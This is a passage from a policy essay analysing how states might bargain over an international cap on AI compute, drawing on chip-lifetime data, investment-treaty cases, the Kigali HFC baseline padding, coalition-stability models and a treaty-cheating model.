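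The demand would come instead from states with shares in frontier developers, which would want to protect existing models. The draft by Scher and colleagues already gives them most of this protection by letting existing models stay in use, partly for practical reasons. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that developers had trained above the proposed limit as of mid-2025. Many are free to download, and no government could recall the copies.

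The exemption would lose value over time, however, because the draft's limit on post-training would apply to every old model. For Grok 4, that limit is 0.02% of the compute used in the original training run. Developers could make only small corrections, so the model would gradually go out of date. Shareholders would have a product that sold well for a while but had no successor.

A harder case is a training run in progress on the day the agreement starts. A developer nine-tenths of the way through would have spent most of the money, and its government could make the case that Hughes made for his nearly finished ships. As written, the draft would stop the run, since a state that discovers a run above the limit has to halt it. A good reason to be strict is that the unfinished model would probably be the most capable one in existence, and nobody could know in advance what it would be able to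 do, whereas Hughes knew what a finished battleship was.

The prediction should hold best for a stock cap, which would make owners turn off chips that still earned money or leave new data halls empty. How hard owners would fight the cap depends a good deal on how long the chips would have lasted without it.

### How long chips last

Scher and colleagues mention in passing that an AI chip's life cycle is typically only a few years, to explain why they would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips. The large cloud companies assume somewhat longer lives in their accounts, which raises their current reported profits. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened its estimate for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. The investor Michael Burry argued in late 2025 that the true figure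 was two or three years, but cloud companies were then still renting out Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020.

If chips last five years, an exemption that ended when each chip retired could delay the limit only briefly. Suppose the chips in the example are evenly spread in age. Twenty of the 100 units retire each year, so if nobody replaces them for one year, the total falls to 80. A would then have 56 units, B 16 and C 8, which are their quotas by installed stock, and nobody would have switched off a working chip.

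Real stocks are much younger than that. Epoch AI estimates that the peak capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 2.6 times in a year, which implies that more than 60 percent of it was under a year old. If growth had been that fast for several years, only a fifth of the stock would be older than about 20 months. That fifth would reach the age of five in about three years and four months. With a three-year life, the wait would be about 16 months. A timed exemption would therefore delay a 20 percent cut by between one and four years, which may be a reasonable concession to bring A and B into an agreement. The delay would look much less reasonable to somebody who expected superintelligence within that time.

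Owners usually retire a chip because a newer one does the same work with less electricity, and only sometimes because it has broken. If a stock cap made compute scarce, old chips would earn more and their owners would keep them running longer. An exemption that lasted until a chip wore out would then be open-ended, so the agreement would need to end it at a fixed date or chip age, like the twenty years in the naval treaty.

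Owners also invest in the campus, including its substation and cooling, which they expect to use for several generations of hardware. Financiers commonly plan these projects over ten to twenty years, according to *AI Data Center Buildout*, a note that the American law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote to attract investors as clients. A state such as the UAE would therefore want to protect its right to refill its data halls with new chips. If negotiators exempt only existing chips, the exemption ends in a few years. If they exempt the site or the state, it lasts as long as anybody keeps replacing the hardware, which in effect grants a permanent quota based on installed stock. A finance ministry might walk out of the talks over losing this broader exemption.

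### Compensation and foreign owners' claims

Governments could also pay owners to comply. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy chips outright and house them in monitored buildings, or let owners keep control and offer them subsidised electricity. Governments would also buy broken chips, at a lower price, so that inspectors could certify their destruction and nobody could repair them in secret. These payments are meant to bring small clusters under monitoring. Paying owners to switch off working chips would cost far more. At the draft's 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, a fifth of the 15 million H100-equivalents Epoch AI had counted by January 2026 would cost about $94 billion. This figure may be too high, because used chips are cheaper than new ones and newer designs cost less per unit of computing, but it also leaves out the buildings and any lost profit.

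Foreign owners might be able to claim compensation whether or not the host country offered it. More than 2,600 investment agreements were in force at the end of 2023. Many of them let an investor from one member country take another member's government to an international tribunal, which can award damages but usually won't order the government to reverse its policy. The law firm Quinn Emanuel thinks shares, loans, land leases, grid connections and tax agreements may all qualify for protection, though it wants work from investors and reads the law from their side.

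The most relevant case is probably Germany's 2011 decision to close its nuclear power stations early. Vattenfall, which is owned by the Swedish state, claimed 4.3 billion euros under an energy treaty, and Germany settled in 2021 for 1.425 billion. A sovereign fund with a data centre abroad could bring a similar claim, so an investor state might sue a host for obeying a cap that the investor state had refused to sign.

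In a smaller Canadian case, Ontario stopped offshore wind projects, citing scientific uncertainty, although it had already signed a contract with the company Windstream. The tribunal awarded Windstream 25.2 million Canadian dollars, finding that the government had done relatively little to settle the scientific question and had left the company in legal limbo. A host that capped compute because of a disputed risk would be safer from similar claims if it funded research on the risk and gave owners a clear answer about their contracts.

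Hosts that made individual promises are the most exposed to investor claims. Spain cut its subsidies for solar and other renewable power after the 2008 financial crisis and has faced more than fifty cases. Tribunals tended to side with Spain when investors had relied on a general law, and with investors when they could point to a promise about their own plant. Data-centre hosts usually win a big campus by promising a particular company land, power and tax terms, so their position is closer to that of Spain in the cases it tended to lose.

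Investors cannot always bring these claims, win them or collect the award. Many treaties make exceptions for security, and tribunals often accept a rule that applies to everyone and serves a real public purpose. It is still unclear how tribunals will treat security measures against digital infrastructure, because Huawei's 2022 case against Sweden over its exclusion from 5G networks is pending. Some investors have no treaty to use. The United States has no bilateral investment treaty with the UAE, for example, so an American operator in Abu Dhabi would have to rely on its contract or on a subsidiary in a third country. Members of a cap could also agree that complying with it does not breach the investment treaties between them, although investors from countries outside the cap could still sue. Some governments don't pay the awards against them. ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, found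 in a study of awards up to 2021 that states settled or complied in about 90 percent of cases with a known outcome, but Spain's unpaid awards later rose from eight to fifteen in a single year.

In bargaining, the threat of claims probably matters most because it gives host states a reason to ask for time. Tribunals consider whether a government offered a transition period, so a host that phased in a cap over five years would have a better defence than one that imposed it overnight. A host's lawyers might therefore ask for a slower timetable even if its ministers were willing to comply at once.

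### What governments have done so far

As of late November 2026, no government seems to have publicly asked for an exemption from a compute cap. This is weak evidence of what they would want, since nobody has proposed a cap to them in a negotiation. The smaller limits they have placed on data centres and AI are better evidence, and these have generally exempted what already existed.

Singapore stopped the construction of new data centres in 2019 because of their electricity use, and began lifting the ban in stages in 2022. Ireland's energy regulator stopped new grid connections for data centres around Dublin in 2021. In December 2025 it began allowing them again, but required new data centres to have on-site generators or batteries that match the power they can draw from the grid. Both rules applied to new projects, so existing data centres kept running, with less competition than before.

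Rules on AI have worked similarly. The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 counted only new purchases against a country's allowance, not chips it already had. The EU's AI Act, as adopted, gave developers of general-purpose models on the market before August 2025 two more years to comply. No investor state had to win the exemption at a treaty conference in any of these cases. Officials included it because taking things away from their owners is slow and unpopular, and they would probably do the same in a first draft of a compute cap.

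An exemption for chips on order would be the harder request. Japan got an exception for a nearly finished ship, and the Soviet Union got one for factories in a published plan, by showing that they had begun these before the talks. A host with signed contracts and half-built data halls could make the same argument, and its case would be stronger the more it had built by the cut-off date.

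## Building compute before the talks begin

The prospect of a cap could speed up public investment in compute or slow it down. A government has a reason to build sooner if it expects half-built data halls to raise its quota, and a reason to wait if it expects its quota not to depend on what it owns, because it may have to leave new chips switched off.

In the earlier example with four states and a cap of 80 units, B has 20 of the world's 100 units, so a split by installed stock gives it a quota of 16. If B installs ten more units before the baseline date and nobody else builds anything, it has 30 units out of 110, and its quota rises to about 21.8.

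| Rule B expects | B's quota with 20 units | B's quota with 30 units |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 80, split by installed stock | 16 | 21.8 |
| Every state cuts a fifth from its own stock | 16 | 24 |
| Cap of 80, split by population | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cap of 80, split by stock on a date already past | 16 | 16 |

When the total is fixed, B's gain comes out of the other states' quotas, with A losing about 5 units and C about 0.7. When each state cuts from its own stock, the other states lose nothing, but the world limit rises from 80 to 88. Under the last two rules, B can't run any of the new chips and may have wasted the money it spent on them.

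Dividing quotas in proportion to existing stock gives states with little compute a stronger incentive to build before the talks than it gives states with a lot. Ten new units would raise A's quota by only 2.2, since A already has most of the total, but would raise D's from nothing to 7.3. D is probably too poor to build them. A small, rich state like B is better placed to gain, at least until the others also build. If A, B and C all enlarged their stocks by half, their quotas would be unchanged, and 70 units would stand idle instead of 20.

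A training-run cap involves no quotas, so no state would gain by building early. States also have less reason to build early if they doubt that a cap will be split by existing stock. If B thought there was a one-in-ten chance of such a cap, its ten extra units would bring an expected 0.6 units of quota, which would hardly affect a decision it was making for commercial reasons.

### Polluting more to bargain better

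Economists have studied a similar temptation in climate talks. Beccherle and Tirole (2010), in *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, model two regions and two periods. In the first period each region sets its own policy, for instance how much polluting equipment to install. In the second they negotiate limits on emissions and can pay each other. Dirty equipment makes later cuts more expensive. No formula turns the equipment into a quota, so it matters only through bargaining. A region's total payoff is

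u + f + α(S − f − f′)

where u is the benefit from its early policy, f is what it would get in the second period if the talks failed (its fallback), f′ is the other region's fallback, S is what the two would get together under an agreement, and α is the region's share of the gain from agreeing.

Suppose an agreement is worth 100 to two regions together, each region's fallback is 30, and they split the gain from agreeing equally (α = ½). Each region ends up with 50. Now one region installs equipment that would badly hurt its neighbour if the talks failed. The neighbour's fallback drops to 20, and the agreement is worth only 96 because cutting pollution now costs more. The polluter gets 30 + ½(96 − 50) = 53 and the neighbour gets 43. The pair loses 4, but the polluter gains 3, before subtracting the cost of the equipment. Beccherle and Tirole call this the brinkmanship effect, and it is strongest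 for a region with a lot of bargaining power.

Even when the talks succeed, a region with little bargaining power ends up close to where it would be if they failed. It therefore prepares for failure, and since it would emit more without a deal, it spends less on cleaning up before the talks. If the harm from each extra tonne grows as pollution rises, the region has another reason to keep its emissions high, because committing to high emissions can push the other region into cutting its own.

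All of this leaves emissions after the agreement higher than if the regions had agreed at the start. But expecting talks does not necessarily make regions pollute more than expecting none. In the paper's example about replacing polluting buildings and equipment, early investment is the same in both cases, though under other assumptions late talks leave the world with more pollution than no talks would. The model therefore gives a stronger reason not to delay a compute cap than to expect that the prospect of one alone would set off a building rush.

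When governments give companies permits for future emissions, later cuts become harder. Beccherle and Tirole therefore advise countries that can't yet agree on an ambitious treaty to at least limit such permits. Long guarantees of land and power for data centres would similarly make it harder to limit compute later, especially where an investment treaty lets the company claim damages.

### When clean investment invites a deeper cut

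The economist Bård Harstad considers the opposite kind of investment, which makes limits easier to meet. In an example he gave to the University of Oslo, Denmark had spent heavily on wind power, and Poland argued in European talks that Denmark could therefore cut emissions more easily. A country that expects others to use this argument against it has less reason to buy wind turbines.

Harstad (2010), in *Incomplete Contracts in Dynamic Games*, writes a country's energy use as y = g + R, where g is the energy that pollutes and R is the energy from clean equipment. Each unit of clean equipment costs K. A treaty can limit g, but it leaves R to each country. Let s be the present value of the part of a unit that survives until the next talks, as a fraction of the unit's price. If n countries invested in their common interest, each would treat a unit as costing K(1 − s), because the surviving part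 reduces what must be bought later. Under a short treaty, each country treats a unit as costing K(1 − s/n), because the others will use its surviving equipment to press it for a deeper cut. With ten countries and s at 0.8, each treats a unit as costing 92 percent of its price instead of 20 percent, so countries buy too few.

Harstad's remedy is a long treaty that governments renegotiate before it expires, as they do with trade agreements. *Designing Climate Treaties*, his 2015 policy brief for the Harvard Project on Climate Agreements, warns that very short commitments can leave countries worse off than having no treaty.

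The two models are consistent, since in both a state does better if cutting back would hurt it more. For AI, the closest equivalent to a wind turbine is anything that makes a low limit easier to live with, such as algorithms that get more out of each chip. If a country's developers trained good models with little compute, other states might argue that it needed fewer chips than its rivals. I doubt this would discourage much research, though, because efficient algorithms attract customers with or without a treaty and are much easier to hide than a wind farm.

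### What carries over to chips

Both models depend on the investment lasting until the talks. Chips last several years, which is long enough if the wait is short, but the world's stock has been growing so fast that an early purchase soon becomes a small share of it. Ten units bought when the world has 100 would be about 1.5 percent of the total two years later if the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year. A state that wanted to pad its baseline would do better to buy just before the baseline date, but it would have to know that date in advance. It would also need a supplier that could deliver in time, and a host that has to wait for American export licences can't rush an order. Substations and buildings keep their value in bargaining for longer.

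Beccherle and Tirole assume that pollution harms a region no matter who emits it. The fear of losing control of AI is roughly similar, although one enormous training run may matter more than the world's total compute. The fear of domination is different, because a government worries about its rival's chips and feels safer with its own. Brinkmanship fits this second fear well, since the United States or China could make a breakdown in talks look worse to the other by having more chips ready for the next large run. The UAE could threaten much less, and in the model a weak party builds for the case where no agreement is reached.

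In bargaining over emissions, one effect pushes a rival into cutting its own emissions. With compute, that effect probably reverses, because when one power builds data centres, the other tends to build more. A government that expected this would have some reason to hold back from building.

In Harstad's model, all countries are identical and take part in the treaty, which he describes as an idealised case. Compute is distributed far more unequally among countries. In both models, governments also know that talks are coming, but no government knows whether there will be talks on a compute cap.

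### Refrigerants sold at a loss

The clearest evidence of padding comes from China. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant gases that warm the climate. Developed countries' baselines were based on 2011 to 2013, which had already passed, while those of China and many other developing countries were based on 2020 to 2022, still more than three years away.

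Chinese producers expected quotas to follow sales in those years, so they sold as much as they could. The financial newspaper 证券时报 (2023) (*Securities Times*) reported that Juhua, one of the largest, sold 46 percent more HFCs in 2020 than in 2019, at prices 32 percent lower, and that its profit fell from 899 million yuan to 95 million. Producers were quoting 12,000 to 14,000 yuan a tonne for R32, a common air-conditioning gas that cost about 18,000 to make. By September 2022 their plants could produce 502,000 tonnes of R32 a year, about twice their 2021 output.

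The pandemic also depressed demand, so the quota race explains only part of the fall in prices. But one company stopped making R32 once it estimated that its past sales would earn enough quota, and an employee of another asked why anybody would sell at a loss in 2023, when sales no longer counted toward quotas. China's environment ministry also wrote in *《2024年度氢氟碳化物配额总量设定与分配实施方案（征求意见稿）》编制说明*, the drafting note to its quota plan for 2024, that producers had kept supplies ample during the base years to raise their quotas.

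A high baseline raises a country's limits for a long time. China has to cut 10 percent from its baseline by 2029 and 80 percent by 2045, so each extra tonne a year in the base period still allows 0.9 tonnes of annual production in 2029 and 0.2 tonnes after 2045. *China's HFC emissions exceed 20 per cent of global total*, published by the Australian trade body VASA, estimates that Chinese consumption could legally grow by up to 15 percent. Padding the baseline accounts for only part of that, because the treaty also adds 65 percent of the baseline for an older family of refrigerants.

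This evidence is about companies, and the Chinese government partly worked against them. On 28 December 2021 it announced a freeze on new capacity for five HFCs, starting four days later. According to Inside Climate News' *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants* (2022), plants that already had an approved environmental assessment could still expand. The freeze also came late, since existing plants could already make about twice as much R32 as they were selling.

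Fishing fleets, by contrast, may not expand before quotas are set, even when owners have a motive to. Most fisheries that divide a total catch into individual quotas do so at least partly by past catch, so buying bigger boats beforehand could earn an owner a larger share. But a witness before the Canadian parliament's fisheries committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, could not recall fleets doing this and thought it too risky. One person's memory is thin evidence, but his reason is sensible, since an owner who borrows to build up a catch record loses badly if the regulator chooses another way to divide the catch.

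The Chinese producers took much less risk, because the treaty had already named the base years. Compute is currently closer to the fisheries, since nobody knows what rule would apply or from when. If governments agreed on a baseline year before it began, chip owners would know in advance which year counted, as the producers did.

### A date already past

Negotiators can prevent padding by choosing a baseline date that has already passed, as they did in the Montreal Protocol and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States did something similar with HFCs. Its law took effect on 27 December 2020, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs)*. The EPA then based each company's allowance on its three highest years between 2011 and 2019. The protection was imperfect, since companies had known since 2016 that limits were probably coming and could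 have raised their sales from 2017 to 2019. The agency also gave some allowances to new entrants, and D would want a compute treaty to do the same.

Backdating works badly when a lot of construction is under way. Suppose negotiators count only the 100 units already installed while A and B are each building 30 more. A would finish with 100 units and a quota of 56, and B with 50 units and a quota of 16, leaving 78 units idle between them. Both would be reluctant to sign and could press for a later date. If other states expected them to succeed, those states would have a reason to start building too.

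The baseline date also becomes outdated quickly. If the stock of chips grows 2.6-fold a year, a two-year-old baseline covers only about 15 percent of the chips now in place. For a state that has built most of its compute since then, the rule would be almost as harsh as having no baseline.

Someone would also have to establish what each state owned on the chosen day. China's ministry sent outside inspectors to check every HFC producer's base-year figures. Chips would be harder to check because they pass through resellers and smugglers, and owners may have moved them since. Negotiators could avoid a date by listing sites, as the Washington treaty did with the battleships to be scrapped, a precedent that Scher and colleagues mention. They would then have to bargain over each campus on the list, and a state might insist on keeping one, as Japan did with the battleship *Mutsu*.

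The United States and China could announce now that any later agreement will count only chips installed by a certain day. This would require little of them and would not commit them to a cap. But other governments might not believe the announcement while both powers kept building.

### The reasons governments give

It is unclear whether any government is already building compute because it expects limits. A government doing so would have good reason to keep quiet, since admitting it would invite calls for an earlier baseline. The nearest known case involves companies trying to secure supplies rather than raise a quota. In 2023 Chinese internet firms ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips because they expected the United States to tighten its export controls.

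States usually justify building compute publicly on grounds of independence and growth. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the dangers of relying on data centres abroad or in foreign hands: espionage, sabotage, price rises and political interference. It found significant interest in sovereign cloud computing in the United States, Europe and China. Japan spent nearly $1 billion on its Fugaku supercomputer, mainly for science. India wants cheap chip time for its start-ups, and the Gulf states want industries that will outlast oil.

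The timing fits these motives better than a race for quotas. India and the UAE had announced their plans well before the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slower pace. The plan for mid-sized countries to build frontier models jointly comes closest to strategic building, and a government that joined it might well ask for a bigger quota in later talks.

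## Whether unequal stakes make a broad agreement harder or easier

The governments that would lose most from a compute cap are also the ones whose compliance matters most, and any of them could undermine the cap by staying out. That is a good reason to expect unequal stakes to make agreement harder. But if a few owners hold nearly all the compute, negotiators have to win over only a few governments, and the states that would gain from a cap could pay them to join. On this view, agreement would be harder if every state owned a moderate amount, because each would have something to protect and little to offer the others.

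Both sides accept that a cap creates losers. They disagree about whether the winners could afford to compensate the losers, and whether they would do so or leave others to pay.

### Buying one owner's consent

Suppose, separately from the earlier quota example, that a cap works only if A, a large owner of compute, complies. B and C own little compute. The cap is worth 40 to A, which would also suffer in an AI catastrophe, but A would lose 60 by complying. The cap is worth 20 each to B and C, and each would lose 5 by complying.

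| State | Benefit | Cost | Net, no payments | Net, if B and C pay 10 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | −20 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| C | 20 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Total | 80 | 70 | 10 | 10 |

The three states together gain 10 from the cap, but A will reject it unless the others pay it at least 20. B and C each gain 15, so neither can pay A alone, but they can if each pays about 10. If either refuses to pay, the other can't make up the difference, so the cap fails and the state that refused loses the 5 it would have kept.

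B might still hold back if it doubted that C would contribute, because 10 alone achieves nothing. Conditional pledges would solve this. Each state would put its 10 in escrow and get it back if the total fell short of 20.

If the cap is instead worth 25 to each of B and C, the total gain triples to 30, and either state could pay A's 20 alone and still come out 5 ahead. But a state that pays nothing keeps the full 25, so B and C each wait for the other to pay. One of them will probably give in eventually, but A keeps building in the meantime, and agreement takes longer even though the cap is worth more.

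Real non-investor states resemble thirty small payers more than two large ones. If thirty states had a surplus of 1 each, any twenty could buy A's consent, and each would hope to be among the ten that paid nothing. A treaty that took effect only when all thirty had paid would make every payment formally essential. But few governments would believe that the others would abandon a cap on frontier AI because one small state was late with its share.

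A also has a reason to overstate its loss, because only its officials and companies know what its data centres would have earned. If A claimed in the original example that complying would cost 75, its loss would appear to be 35. B and C have only 30 between them, so the deal would fail even though A would have accepted 20.

A sincere disagreement about the danger is a harder obstacle to agreement than a bluff. If A thinks frontier AI is less dangerous than the others do and values the cap at 25, it honestly expects to lose 35, and no escrow arrangement will help. Payments can make up for a large investment, but they work poorly for a government that sees little to fear, because they would have to cover almost its whole cost.

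Public ownership of a campus makes payment simpler in one respect, because money paid to the government reaches the party that bears the loss. In the United States, most of the loss would fall on private companies and their shareholders, so the federal government would have to pass the money on or face their lobbying.

### Why large groups tend to fall apart

Economists have studied this problem for more than thirty years, mostly in the context of pollution treaties. They call a coalition stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, a literature review by Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), reports that in the founding papers, typically only two or three countries join without added incentives.

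Suppose all states are identical, each unit of compute a state gives up is worth 1 to every state, including itself, and a state that gives up q units loses q²/2. A state acting alone gives up one unit, because giving up more would lose it more than it gains. Members of a coalition also count the benefit to each other, so in a group of ten each gives up ten units. If one member leaves, it goes back to giving up one unit, and the other nine give up nine each.

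| Members | Units each gives up | Cost a leaver saves | Benefit a leaver loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 49.5 | 18 |

In the models, a country in a two-member agreement loses by leaving. In a three-member agreement it neither gains nor loses, and is assumed to stay. With four or more members it gains by leaving, and gains more the larger the group, because it still gets nearly all the benefit of the others' restraint.

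All of this assumes that the remaining members keep the treaty going after one leaves. Grabisch and colleagues contrast this with work that assumes any departure ends the treaty and returns every country to acting alone. In the example, a country that left a ten-state treaty would then see its net gain fall from 50 to 9.5, so nobody would leave.

For compute, each assumption suits different states. If either the United States or China withdrew from a cap, the other would probably not stay under it, so each knows that leaving would end the agreement. If Kenya withdrew, the others would carry on. The pessimistic result therefore applies mainly to the small members, whose compute matters least but whose money, inspectors or trade restrictions the agreement might need. If ten equal powers each held a tenth of the world's chips, any of them could more plausibly hope to leave while the rest continued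 than the United States or China can now.

### Countries that differ

In the models, differences between countries usually make a broad agreement harder if the countries can't pay each other. *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation* (Finus and McGinty, 2015) gives each country its own share of the benefits and its own cost curve. If countries differ only in benefits or only in costs, stable coalitions have fewer than three members, unless three countries are alike. The coalitions are just as small if the countries that benefit most also have the highest costs of contributing.

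A compute cap fits this last case if governments mainly fear domination by a rival. States without compute would then benefit most from a cap but have almost nothing to give up. The leading states could give up a great deal, but the benefit would go to others.

Finus and McGinty find one case in which every country joins without payments. Two of ten countries get 84 percent of the benefits, and their costs rise more than a thousand times more slowly than the other countries' costs. All ten stay, and together they contribute about 2.4 times what they would without a treaty. Finus and McGinty concede that these values are extreme. The equivalent for compute would be if the United States and China were both the largest owners and by far the most frightened. The other eight signatures would then add very little.

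Pavlova and de Zeeuw (2012), in *Asymmetries in international environmental agreements*, also obtained large coalitions without payments, but only by including countries that gain a lot from polluting, suffer little from pollution and hardly contribute. They conclude that, without payments, a small coalition of countries that matter is always better than a large one of countries that don't. The autumn declarations of 2026 deserve the same suspicion, since it is easy to collect many signatories for a text that requires none of them to give anything up.

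Payments change the outcome. The scheme Finus and McGinty use gives every member what it would have had by staying outside, plus a share of whatever is left. It works only if something is left. In the example with A, B and C, the original cap easily meets this condition because the cap collapses if anyone leaves, so an outsider gets nothing. The condition isn't met when B and C value the cap at 30. The three would gain 30 together, but B and C could each get at least 25 by staying out, so the agreement would shrink to A and one payer.

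Whether payments can hold a large group together depends mainly on how concentrated the benefits are. If two countries get 65 and 30 percent of the benefits and the rest share 5 percent, every country stays, whatever its costs. If all countries benefit equally, at most three will stay, even with payments. This suggests that a broad agreement would be hard to sustain if a rogue superintelligence threatened every country alike, because they would all benefit about equally from preventing it.

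Benefits in proportion to economic size do little to make a broad agreement stable. For countries with similar cost curves, Finus and McGinty (2019), in *The anti-paradox of cooperation*, test stability by adding up the squares of each member's share of the coalition's benefits. A group of three always passes, so the United States, the European Union (counted as one member) and China would be stable. A group of four needs a total of at least 0.4. Adding India to the other three gives about 0.31, so at least one member would leave. The assumption of similar cost curves is very rough for compute because chips are spread so unevenly, but the exercise shows how concentrated benefits must be for a broad agreement to hold.

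These models also assume that every country's contribution adds to the total, so that one country's restraint can make up for another's excess. If a single reckless project could cause the catastrophe, safety would depend on the least careful state that had enough chips, which economists call a weakest-link problem. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology*, find that identical countries then need no treaty. Countries that differ do need one, and it fails unless they can pay each other. With payments, even an agreement of all countries can be stable, particularly when most would have done little on their own and a few would have done a lot, but cooperation tends to gain least in those cases. A cap that many states want and one or two large chip owners resist is the opposite case, with most states willing to do a lot and a few willing to do little.

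### A leader that expects to win

Only one of these models concerns AI. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study AI chips fitted with a secure processor that can prove what the chip has been doing. In an appendix, they model whether two rival powers would keep a treaty that relied on such chips. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the work.

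Each power gets 1 if both respect the treaty. If one cheats, the treaty collapses and they race. The race ends in a catastrophe with probability P(doom), which leaves both with 0. Otherwise one power wins and gets U(W), and the loser gets 0. Let P(W|D) be the chance that the first power to cheat wins the race. Neither wants to cheat as long as

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest values of 1.5 for winning and 0.1 for the risk of catastrophe. The 0.1 rests partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5 percent. With these values, the treaty holds if the first to cheat has less than a 74 percent chance of winning. They think inspectors could usually detect cheating early enough to keep the chance below that.

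Signing in the first place is harder, because one power may already be ahead. Aarne and Petrie write that a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning may still want to join, given plausible values. It would not join at their example values, where winning is worth 1.5, the treaty is worth 1, and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent. Staying out would then be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, slightly more than the treaty. The leader would sign if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 percent, or if winning were worth less than about 1.4.

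They add that the laggard could offer concessions. The table shows how large these would have to be for a leader with an 80 percent chance.

| Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe | Leader gets from racing | Laggard gets from racing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20% | 0.96 | 0.24 | Leader signs unpaid |
| 1.5 | 10% | 1.08 | 0.27 | Leader signs for 0.08 |
| 2 | 10% | 1.44 | 0.36 | Leader signs for 0.44 |
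| 2.5 | 10% | 1.80 | 0.45 | No deal: leader needs 0.80, laggard has 0.55 |

The leader's odds of winning affect the size of the payment but not whether a deal is possible. Racing is worth U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) to the two powers together, whatever their individual odds, and the treaty is worth 2. A deal is therefore possible whenever the first figure is below 2, provided that the leader gains as much from a concession as the laggard loses by making it. With even odds and the example values, both would sign without any payment. Unequal odds create a need for compensation, but the laggard can offer enough unless the powers value winning very highly.

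States may well be tempted to cheat on an agreement. Aarne and Petrie say that U(W), the value a state places on winning, would be between 2 and 10 if states valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size, and that a value of 2 or more makes cheating very tempting. Their model treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction, so a government that would much rather be conquered than destroyed has more reason to race than it would in the model.

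The form of the concession also matters. The laggard could accept a smaller chip quota or agree to exempt the leader's existing chips. Either concession would cost it no money and would make the treaty easier to sign. But the leader would keep its head start, which would improve its odds of winning if it later cheated, so the treaty would be harder to maintain. Offering the leader favorable trade terms or a concession in an unrelated dispute would avoid this problem.

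### What states without compute can offer

States outside the two superpowers have no moves in that game, but they could change its payoffs. Offering money is the least promising way. Buying out a fifth of the world's AI chips might take about $94 billion, roughly 75 times the whole budget of the IndiaAI Mission. The payments would also go from poorer governments to the richest. A finance minister in Nairobi could not defend paying American data-centre owners, even if the calculation favoured it.

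Control over chip-making is worth far more to an owner than cash. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods on the international control list for nuclear technology, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. High-bandwidth memory, for example, comes almost entirely from two South Korean firms and one American one. The Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan could use their position to make threats, as in the middle-power plan, or to promise to supply only members of the cap. An owner that fears being overtaken while it stands still would value that promise highly. In the example with A, B and C, the promise lowers A's cost, which works as well as paying A. In the model by Aarne and Petrie, it lowers a cheat's chance of winning, because the cheat would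 have to race with the chips it already had.

Customers are the next best thing to offer. A developer that can't train larger models will depend for a while on selling its existing ones, and governments could guarantee it a market by refusing AI services from countries outside the cap. India's market would be valuable. But buyers would give up cheaper or better services from outsiders.

A cap on installed chips would make cheap power a weaker bargaining tool as soon as the cap took effect, because it would remove much of the reason to search the world for spare electricity. Cheap power would keep more of its value under a cap on training runs.

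The value of legitimacy is hard to estimate. Broad membership would make inspections and sanctions look more like law enforcement and less like two powers policing everyone else. It might also make leaving more embarrassing, which would help keep members in if the embarrassment were great enough. Grabisch and colleagues show in an example that a penalty for leaving can enlarge the stable coalition. But Canada left the Kyoto Protocol and the United States left the Paris Agreement, both of which had very wide membership, so embarrassment alone probably won't stop a government that has stronger reasons to leave.

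### What owners can offer in return

Non-investor states also need a reason to join, especially if joining means losing foreign AI services or promising never to train a large model. The sums involved are much smaller than for investor states. One percent of the world's AI chips, on Epoch AI's count, would be about 150,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times India's national pool. At the price in MIRI's draft, these would cost less than $5 billion. MIRI also suggests letting members use the coalition's clusters for socially useful work, giving poorer countries technical help, and having richer countries pay a larger share of the monitoring costs.

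Under Belfield's plan, only countries whose regulation an international agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. This addresses free riding directly, because a country that didn't sign would still benefit from a safer world but couldn't import the chips. The reward is weaker for a country that was never going to buy many, which might care more about keeping access to good models for its hospitals and schools. Access to American models is also only a modest inducement while China gives its models away. It would become a strong one if both powers joined the cap and made access to their models depend on membership.

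States could also ask for a say in the rules. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that accept only software updates approved by several governments, which together decide what the chips may compute. If updates expire, an approver can refuse to sign new ones until the others concede something, such as a fairer distribution of AI's benefits. Aarne and Petrie think this leverage might be useful, but also dangerous because a small group could hold the entire industry hostage. An owner of most of the world's chips would be reluctant to give such a veto to a state with none.

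### The ozone fund

The Montreal Protocol shows how payments and delays have worked in practice. In 1987 rich countries made and used most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but India and China expected to need far more of them as refrigerators spread. Neither signed, despite the ten-year delay for developing countries. In their view, they were being asked to give up cheap refrigerants because of damage others had done.

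In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover developing countries' agreed extra costs of switching to other chemicals, such as the cost of re-equipping a refrigerator factory. Developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on its executive committee. The first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if India and China joined. China did so in 1991 and India in 1992, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

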